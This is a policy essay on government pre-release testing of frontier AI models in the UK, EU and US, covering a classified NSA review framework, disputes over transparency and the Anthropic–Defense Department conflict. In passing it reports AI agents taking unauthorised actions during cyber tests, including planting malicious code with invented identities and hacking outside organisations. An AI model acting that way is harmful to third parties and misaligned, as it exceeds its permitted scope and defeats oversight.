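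Developers gave the institute very good access until the late summer of 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that companies including Google DeepMind were already giving the institute recent frontier models before deployment (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). The institute also tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was otherwise restricted to selected American organisations.

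On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first, which had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Kelly reports that the institute apparently also missed the chance to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British until American agencies had tested them. A senior official gave the reason as "Because they’re American companies" and said the government wanted to secure US systems first, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

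The institute had the same expertise as before and had just found serious problems in Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in cyber tests with the usual safeguards off, the institute's researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to get it approved. If Anthropic had wanted expertise above all, it should have had these researchers test the next version.

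The White House's wishes are the more likely reason Anthropic held back, because the company announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations and that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access. Anthropic may have had its own reasons, though, since it paused some outside cyber evaluations after those incidents.

The administration had reversed its request by 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which matches a count from Politico's story. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. The reversal permits early access but doesn't require it.

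In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for the institute to have legal powers. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, or action when a company and the government disagree about safety. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory testing in early December. He argued that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

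The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* warns that making the UK's AI testing institute a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. If that is right, developers have cooperated with the institute partly because it can't punish them. We can't tell from the British case how much this matters compared with the institute's expertise, because the institute has always had that expertise and has never been able to punish developers.

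### The European Union has legal power but lacks the secrets

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can also fine a company that refuses access for an evaluation.

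The European Commission has no nuclear weapons laboratory and no equivalent of the NSA. EU member states keep control of their own national security, and France is the only one with nuclear weapons. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, which should work fairly well for biology and cybersecurity. For nuclear weapons, the Commission would probably need France to lend it people who can tell whether a model's answers are correct, and France has no obligation to do so.

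Martino Lena argues that the companies' own criteria still partly determine what counts as safe and when a test is conclusive, so the AI Office could get full access to a model and still lack an independent standard for judging it. A tester with its own expertise would need to rely less on the company's standards.

The EU got its best-documented access through negotiation. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained Mythos 5 in September 2026, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and that the talks over Mythos 5 lasted five months. The talks must have started in about April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

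ENISA's access was not pre-deployment testing, because Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to other users. ENISA is also separate from the AI Office, but the AI Office's new powers may still have helped, since they took effect about five weeks before the news of ENISA's access. The United States had also lifted its temporary ban on foreign users since June, which may have mattered more.

According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, although it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The EU was using its authority to do what expertise could not, since a company can't decline an investigation as easily as an offer of help.

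Both Britain and the EU eventually tested Mythos 5, so their approaches can be compared directly. The British institute reported its findings in August, before ENISA's access became public. Britain's expertise and established relationship seem to have secured access sooner than the EU's new legal powers did. But neither British expertise nor European law gave a foreign tester access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch, and Anthropic followed the wishes of its own government.

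## What changed when the tests themselves became classified?

Since June 2026, the NSA's director has been responsible for setting a secret threshold of hacking ability above which the government asks to examine an AI model. Before that, agencies with classified knowledge lent their specialists to CAISI, a civilian office that gave developers feedback and published some of its work. Developers are now judged by a security agency whose verdict they can't check, and outsiders can see much less of the testing.

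### What President Trump ordered

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which the White House published on 2 June, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process consists of secret tests of hacking ability and a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The framework is the set of rules under which developers bring their models to the government. As Trump described it, a developer that takes part goes through these steps:

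1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. It works with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.
4. It releases the model to those partners, and later to everyone else if it wishes.

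The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. This early access is meant to let a bank or a power company find and fix its own weak points before attackers get a similar tool. Trump set no limit on how long this stage lasts.

He gave the NSA's director the final say on the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. The sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" comes straight after a passage about determining the threshold, so a literal reader could conclude that the director only sets the threshold. Christopher Koopman, who complained on the day of the order about a label that nobody can contest, read the sentence as covering individual models too. He is probably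 right in practice, because the NSA is helping to run the tests.

Trump stated that section 3 authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Agencies therefore could not cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but they kept their existing legal powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which resulted in a worldwide suspension of public access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

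A developer can't rely on the order in court either. Trump included the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that disputed its label would need another law to sue under.

### Why 90 days became 30

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led opposition to the draft, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

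Sacks's argument works if the government's review overlaps with work the company would do anyway. After training a model, a developer needs some weeks to run its own tests and prepare the launch. A 30-day review could fit into that time, but a 90-day review probably couldn't, since the leading developers release new models every few weeks or months.

The shorter period also leaves less time to find and fix a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. If NNSA took as long as President Biden's 2024 memorandum allowed, Trump's entire review period would end before anyone outside the testing agency heard about a problem.

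Officials tightened the timing in August by encouraging companies to share models as close as possible to public release. This makes the tests more realistic, because a half-finished model may behave differently from the one customers will use. But a company that learns of a serious flaw on day 25 has five days to fix it before it must either postpone the release or go ahead anyway.

### From a civilian office to a security agency

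CAISI's testers reported their findings and left the developer to decide how to respond. In the new scheme, Commerce has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A civilian office in the Commerce Department | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Subject of the tests | Several national security risks | Hacking ability |
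| Who sets the standard | No public pass mark | The NSA's director |
| What the developer gets back | Regular feedback | Assessments "as appropriate" |
| What the public sees | Some evaluations, until June 2026 | Almost nothing |

The old arrangement wasn't very open either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't provide for public transparency about testing or cover all the frontier developers.

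There is also a good case for putting the NSA in charge of cyber tests, because its knowledge of hostile states should make it better than CAISI at judging which AI abilities would help those states.

The NSA sets the threshold that determines which models the government can ask to see, but it also has other uses for the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants access to models across the commercial market, as Defense One reported in August. In September, Defense One (2026) described the growing use of AI in the day-to-day work of spy offices. A lower threshold would give the NSA access to more models. There is no public evidence that the agency has set the threshold with this in mind, but only a small group of officials could tell if it had.

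### What a developer learns from its label

A company that knows early whether its model is covered can allow for the review in its launch schedule, prepare a limited release, and consider which customers should get the model first. The label also gives the company a second opinion from people who know what real attackers can do. If the company's own tests suggest the model is fairly harmless but the NSA decides it is covered, the company should probably re-examine the model.

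But the label is a yes-or-no answer, and the developer may get nothing more. Suppose a model breaks into 40% of the practice networks in the developer's own tests, and the NSA then decides that the model is covered. The developer can't tell whether the NSA used harder targets, gave the model more time, or made a scoring mistake. It also can't tell which ability caused concern, so its engineers don't know what to change. And it can't find out whether a competitor's similar model got the same label.

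A company with many models can work out a little more about where the NSA's threshold lies. If a model that scores 50 on the company's own tests isn't covered and one that scores 60 is, the threshold probably lies between those scores, provided that the company's tests and the NSA's rank models in roughly the same way. A large developer could narrow the range with each new model, while a newcomer would have to guess.

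If the NSA wrongly labels a model as covered, the developer loses up to 30 days and has a reason to complain. If it wrongly clears a model, the developer may release it without further precautions. The second mistake is worse for the public and less likely to be discovered, because neither the developer nor the NSA has much reason to look for it.

Companies give up a good deal in return for the label. According to the Congressional Research Service, participants may face more probing questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what their own red-teamers found. The government would also collect sensitive details about several companies' models, which would make its systems attractive to thieves.

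### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

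A White House spokeswoman didn't confirm or explain the instruction, but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans. The simplest explanation is that officials didn't want one office publishing scores for hacking ability while another was classifying them. A published CAISI result could have helped outsiders work out the secret threshold. That would justify holding back cyber results on the strongest American models, but it doesn't explain a halt to all of CAISI's reports.

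Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made roughly this point in his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure and didn't ask it to open up the classified tests. He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

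DeepSeek is a good example for Budd because anyone could already download its models. Publishing their weaknesses revealed no American company's secrets and gave attackers little they couldn't have found themselves. His argument is weaker for an unreleased American model, because a report might describe a flaw before the developer has fixed it. But Budd asked for publication only "to the extent possible", and CAISI could meet that request by publishing its work on open models and delaying the rest by a few months.

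The pause seems to have outlasted its original reason. The White House said it had finished the framework by its August deadline, but in November CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* notes that Chris Fall, who resigned as director in July, had worked at the Energy Department and in the White House science office. That experience was useful for trying to get other agencies to cooperate. Scale AI's DualChem test did come out in October, so some work is still reaching the public through private partners.

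### A framework that only the companies have seen

On 3 August an unnamed White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete, but wouldn't reveal what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump had ordered agencies to classify the benchmarking process but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see details. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

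The secrecy was more awkward because Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed days earlier that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during tests. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results.

Companies got to read the framework the next day. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on these meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described these terms:

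- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- The government keeps models in high-security environments, limits which employees can use them and logs who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

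Leaving out open models is a strange choice if the aim is to stop dangerous hacking tools from spreading. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 showed, but it can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so checking open models before release matters more. The administration may have wanted to avoid discouraging American open models, or may have assumed that none would soon be good enough at hacking to matter. The definition is also looser than the order's wording suggests. A secret test score is at least fixed on the day of the test, whereas officials could stretch "national security risk" to cover almost any model that worried them.

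The order's other main product is GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it on 14 July with a short press release that named no participating companies. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that shields companies from lawsuits for sharing such information. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them, and a senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. A working clearinghouse could be more useful than a label to a developer whose model has just found thousands of flaws in other people's software.

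### The lawsuit over the framework

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. It requested the framework's text, the names of those taking part, the terms and the legal basis, but not the classified tests or the threshold. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that frontier models should face rigorous tests, but that Americans shouldn't have to trust this administration to run them fairly in secret.

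*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government responded quickly with 132 pages, which revealed very little. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request, which The Information describes as an agreement between the two parties. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the documents the narrower request covered.

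It did have to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Description | Main grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, privileged advice |
| 1 | 7 | Draft executive order dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | Privileged advice |
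| 28 | 46 | Messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

This list is the best public evidence of how the scheme works. The 28 messages told companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had given the National Cyber Director's office. So it seems a company proposes its own customers and the White House approves them. The list shows no sign that the NSA or CAISI makes the choice.

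Officials were evidently approving customers before they had finished writing the rules for doing so. The first message went out on 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework was complete. It could concern either OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners the next day, or Anthropic, which was then waiting for permission to restore its models.

The government withheld the framework mainly under the national security exemption, which is hard to reconcile with what the White House official told Axios in August. The exemption applies only to properly classified information, and the official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or classified only parts of it. They also concluded that they couldn't release any passage from the 60 pages. It seems unlikely that every passage had to be withheld, since officials had already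 discussed the document with a group of companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

### Who takes part now?

No public list of participants appears to exist as of early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have almost certainly taken part in some form, since both limited access to models in June while dealing with the government. Google commented on the draft framework, and Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting, but neither step commits a company to anything. Kosiba declined to name the participants that month. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced models to be left out.

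Outsiders don't know whether foreign governments can be trusted partners either. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed this as unanswered, along with which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it. The question had become more pressing in September, when the National Cyber Director's office asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished testing them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the framework required this or the office had simply asked.

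CAISI has become less independent. In early November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting leaves less of a record of who asked for what. It also makes CAISI less attractive to companies that preferred to deal with a technical office.

The TRAINS Taskforce's role under the order is unclear. Its last official update was in May 2026, before Trump signed the order, and he didn't mention the taskforce in the text. Two of its members, the NSA and CISA, help lead the new tests, so the same specialists may be doing similar work under a different name. The taskforce could still be useful for nuclear, chemical and biological risks, which the order doesn't cover, but there is no recent public evidence of what it is doing.

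### Should the rules be secret?

Officials have said little publicly about why they need so much secrecy, but some reasons are easy to guess. Publishing test questions and detailed results carries the risks already familiar from CAISI's work. Questions based on real NSA operations could also reveal what the agency knows about other countries' networks. Even the names of trusted partners could help a thief, who might find it easier to steal a model from a small utility than from the company that made it.

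These reasons are much better for some documents than for others:

| What is secret | Best reason for secrecy | How convincing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers could train on them, and they may draw on real operations | Very |
| Results for one model | They could guide attackers | Very, until the developer fixes the flaws |
| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Fairly |
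| Trusted partners' names | Thieves would know whom to attack | Fairly |
| Framework's text | It may describe how the government protects models | Not very, except for those passages |
| Legal authority | Officials need frank legal advice | Not very, since they can name a law without publishing the advice |

OpenAI publishes its own definition of a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and Anthropic publishes scores from its cyber tests. Neither disclosure seems to have helped attackers much, which weakens the case for a secret threshold. The NSA could describe its threshold in similarly general terms and keep the exact scores to itself.

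Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines the administration approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The think tank is left-leaning and strongly opposed to Trump, and Conner offers no evidence that either has happened. He also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But his examples are worrying even if they are unlikely, because under the current rules nobody outside would find out.

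Smaller companies have the more ordinary complaint that they can't plan for a review framework they haven't read, while their larger competitors commented on a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A security company that doesn't become a trusted partner may also lose customers to one that does, without ever learning why.

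Secrecy can also make the testing worse. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy argues that outside researchers working on this kind of failure can't tell whether the government already tests for it. They may duplicate the government's work, or the failure may go untested because each side assumes the other has covered it.

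Congress could provide some of the missing scrutiny without publishing anything, since members of its intelligence committees can see classified material. Protect Democracy claims that Congress hasn't seen the rules. If that is still true, the administration is withholding the rules from people who could read them safely, and none of the arguments about attackers justify that.

### Would independent assessors solve the problem?

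The most developed compromise comes from Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. She proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profits that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

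These centres would assess models, and federal officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. She also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company, for example, might qualify because a successful attack would cut off people's water.

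The proposal addresses the case for secrecy well. The centres already have secure facilities and staff who do classified work, so the NSA could show the test questions to them alone. Publishing criteria for partners wouldn't reveal the partners' names. Developers would also be somewhat reassured that a second group of experts had looked at the evidence behind a label.

It deals less well with the case against secrecy. The centres depend on the government rather than on money from AI companies, and Liu recommends them partly because they already work with the agencies running the tests. An assessor that gets much of its funding from the Defense Department may hesitate to tell the NSA, part of that department, that its threshold is wrong. The centres would probably be better at catching technical errors, such as a badly scored test, than at resisting political pressure.

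An extra assessor would also take some of the 30 days. Liu thinks the delay is manageable because the centres already have contracts and staff. The agencies could shorten it by having a centre check the benchmark in advance and review a sample of decisions afterwards, instead of reviewing every model before release.

Published criteria would make favouritism harder, but officials could still apply them unevenly. To detect that, someone outside the White House would need to see who applied, who was refused and why. The government could give the names to congressional committees in confidence and publish only totals, such as the number of models it examined, the number it labelled as covered and how often the assessors disagreed with the NSA. These totals would not help an attacker much.

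Liu's proposal also applies only to decisions made under the framework. Independent assessors and clear criteria wouldn't have protected Anthropic on 12 June, when the Commerce Department acted under export-control law.

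## Does the exchange give the government lasting leverage?

So far the exchange has given the government access to models but little visible leverage over their release. Developers have fixed flaws that government testers found, but none is publicly known to have delayed or withheld a model because of a finding from voluntary testing. The government did change several releases in 2026, but as far as outsiders can tell, it did so through legal orders and direct requests, and its testers' expertise played at most a supporting part.

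### Have government tests changed any releases?

The public record contains only voluntary fixes. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within one business day after CAISI demonstrated its attack, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers got past them. Both companies had good commercial reasons to fix these flaws anyway, so these cases are evidence that the government gave useful advice, not that it had leverage.

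Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic presented this as its own decision, prompted by the model's "large increase in capabilities". The company had briefed senior officials at several government agencies before giving any outsiders access to the model. Those officials may have urged caution in private, but neither Anthropic nor the government has said so.

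The best-documented government intervention came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department's export-control directive led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it worked closely with the government to train a classifier that now blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore changed a product and lost 18 days of business, but it was under a legal order, and a private company seems to have brought the flaw to light.

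OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. CNBC's sources said the administration asked for it, but nobody has said publicly whether a test result prompted the request.

The government has firmer control when it is the customer. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Defense Department and cloud companies test each new Claude model before the department approves it for operational use. The department can reject a model, which keeps it off military systems, but Anthropic can still sell it to everyone else.

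Government customers don't always ask for more caution. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make Claude usable for the agency's work.

There could be other cases that nobody has disclosed. A company can't publish a classified finding, and a company that postponed a launch by two weeks would have no reason to announce the delay.

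### Five conditions for lasting leverage

Suppose an agency tells a developer that it will stop helping unless the developer delays a model. The developer has to compare the cost of the delay with the value of the help, allowing for the chance that the agency is bluffing. Let *c* be the cost of doing what the agency asks, *v* the value of the agency's future help, and *p* the probability that the agency would really withdraw it. The threat should work only if

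*c* < *p* × *v*

If a month's delay costs $200 million and the help is worth $20 million, the threat fails even when the developer is certain that the agency means it. These numbers are invented, but delays are probably expensive for companies that release models so often. An agency therefore needs *p* × *v* to be high, and to stay high from one model to the next. Five conditions would help:

1. **The knowledge stays exclusive.** If the developer can hire somebody else with the same knowledge, or work it out alone, it loses little when the agency leaves.
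2. **Each new model needs it again.** An agency that solves a problem once has nothing to withhold next time.
3. **The developer can't keep the benefit after leaving.** A tool or a list of warning signs remains useful after the partnership ends, whereas a test result for last year's model soon goes out of date.
4. **Withdrawal is credible.** The developer has to believe that the agency would accept the loss of its own access to the models.
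5. **The government doesn't need the developer more.** If it does, the developer can make threats of its own.

Even if all five hold, the agency will have little leverage over a developer that doesn't much mind losing the help. This matters a great deal for nuclear testing.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The NSA and IBM made a similar exchange in the 1970s. A bank had asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer, and the NSA gave IBM technical advice on the design. In 1977, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST, which houses CAISI) adopted the design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

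Coppersmith, who helped design DES, explained some of IBM's choices in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that IBM's team knew by 1974 about a powerful way of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then studies how the difference changes as the messages pass through the cipher.

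The attack works because the secret key drops out of the comparison. DES combines the key with each message using an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If *a* and *b* are matching parts of the two messages and *k* is the relevant part of the key, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key. At the next stage, DES looks up each result in a table, and the table produces some differences more often than others. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use these patterns to work out parts of the key.

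IBM made the patterns rare by choosing tables in which a given input difference produces any particular output difference at most a quarter of the time. An attacker has to predict the output difference at many tables in a row, so the chance of success over *n* tables is at most about (1/4)ⁿ.

IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, it kept those reasons secret because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Many people suspected that IBM was keeping quiet to hide a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let somebody read the messages.

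Academics discovered the attack independently about 15 years later. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating it in 1988, Sean Murphy published it in 1990 in an attack on a different cipher, and Biham and Shamir's papers soon followed. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* still called it "a new type of cryptanalytic attack". They estimated that breaking DES this way would require the target to encrypt about 2<sup>47.2</sup> (160 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

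Coppersmith isn't a neutral witness, since he wanted to show that his cipher had no trap door. But the estimate comes from outsiders who were trying to break DES, so it is good evidence that IBM had protected the cipher against the attack. Coppersmith doesn't say that the NSA taught IBM the attack, and IBM's team may well have found it independently, since they had their own name for it, the "T attack".

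DES shows that even a long-kept secret can get out without a leak. Differential cryptanalysis is mathematics, so anyone clever enough could work it out from public information. DES also fails to meet two of the other conditions for leverage. The NSA got IBM's silence for over a decade, but IBM needed the agency's advice on only one design, and the finished cipher stayed strong whether or not IBM ever spoke to the agency again.

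The comparison between DES and AI has limits. IBM's cipher stayed fixed for decades, while a frontier developer keeps producing new models that somebody has to test, so an agency has more chances to make itself needed. The government also decided whether DES would become a national standard, but it makes no equivalent decision about a chatbot. DES is still a fair guide to cyber testing, where secrets may not last 15 years now that AI models can search for software flaws themselves. It is a poor guide to nuclear testing, where secrets should last longer because outsiders have no good way to confirm a guess.

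### How the government broke with Anthropic

In February 2026 the government stopped working with the company that had gone furthest in classified testing, after a dispute about how the armed forces could use Claude, not about test results.

The relationship had been good until then. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Defense Department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then given it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified work. Anthropic also won one of the department's AI contracts in July 2025.

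That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the mass surveillance AI would make possible. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the standoff came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

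Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) quotes him pointing out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security.

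On 27 February, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

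The department made its written case in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim, after Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access a model once the department has installed it. Government lawyers argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update.

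Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because the government had relied on two different procurement laws. The courts have so far given different answers:

- **26 March:** Judge Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the older law.
- **8 April:** The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the action under the other law, passed in 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the needs of a military at war against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".
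- **27 August:** Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process.
- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit upheld Claude's exclusion from the Defense Department's supply chain by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk.
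- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The Defense Department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems for now, including those that contractors supply. But under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies can't simply carry out the president's ban, though they can still end their contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons.

The full court may change this. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The outcome matters for every developer because it will help settle how hard the government can press a company through its contracts.

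### What happened to the testing?

#### Nuclear testing

The nuclear work was disrupted most. NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and it sent the company stop-work orders. In early March, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Lin doesn't say exactly which work the orders covered, but NNSA's evaluations of Claude probably stopped for at least a few weeks.

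Lin's injunction of 26 March restored the situation before the president's order, so NNSA could lawfully have resumed testing. In August, Lin also found that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully when it stopped using Anthropic's products on the president's instructions. But neither ruling requires NNSA to test a model, and there is no public evidence that it has resumed.

Relations with the government have improved since then. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists an 8 October commitment of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science. The Energy Department leads it, so it would be surprising if the department's nuclear agency, NNSA, still refused to deal with the company. This is only an inference about the evaluations, and Anthropic may not have asked NNSA to resume them.

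#### Testing with CAISI

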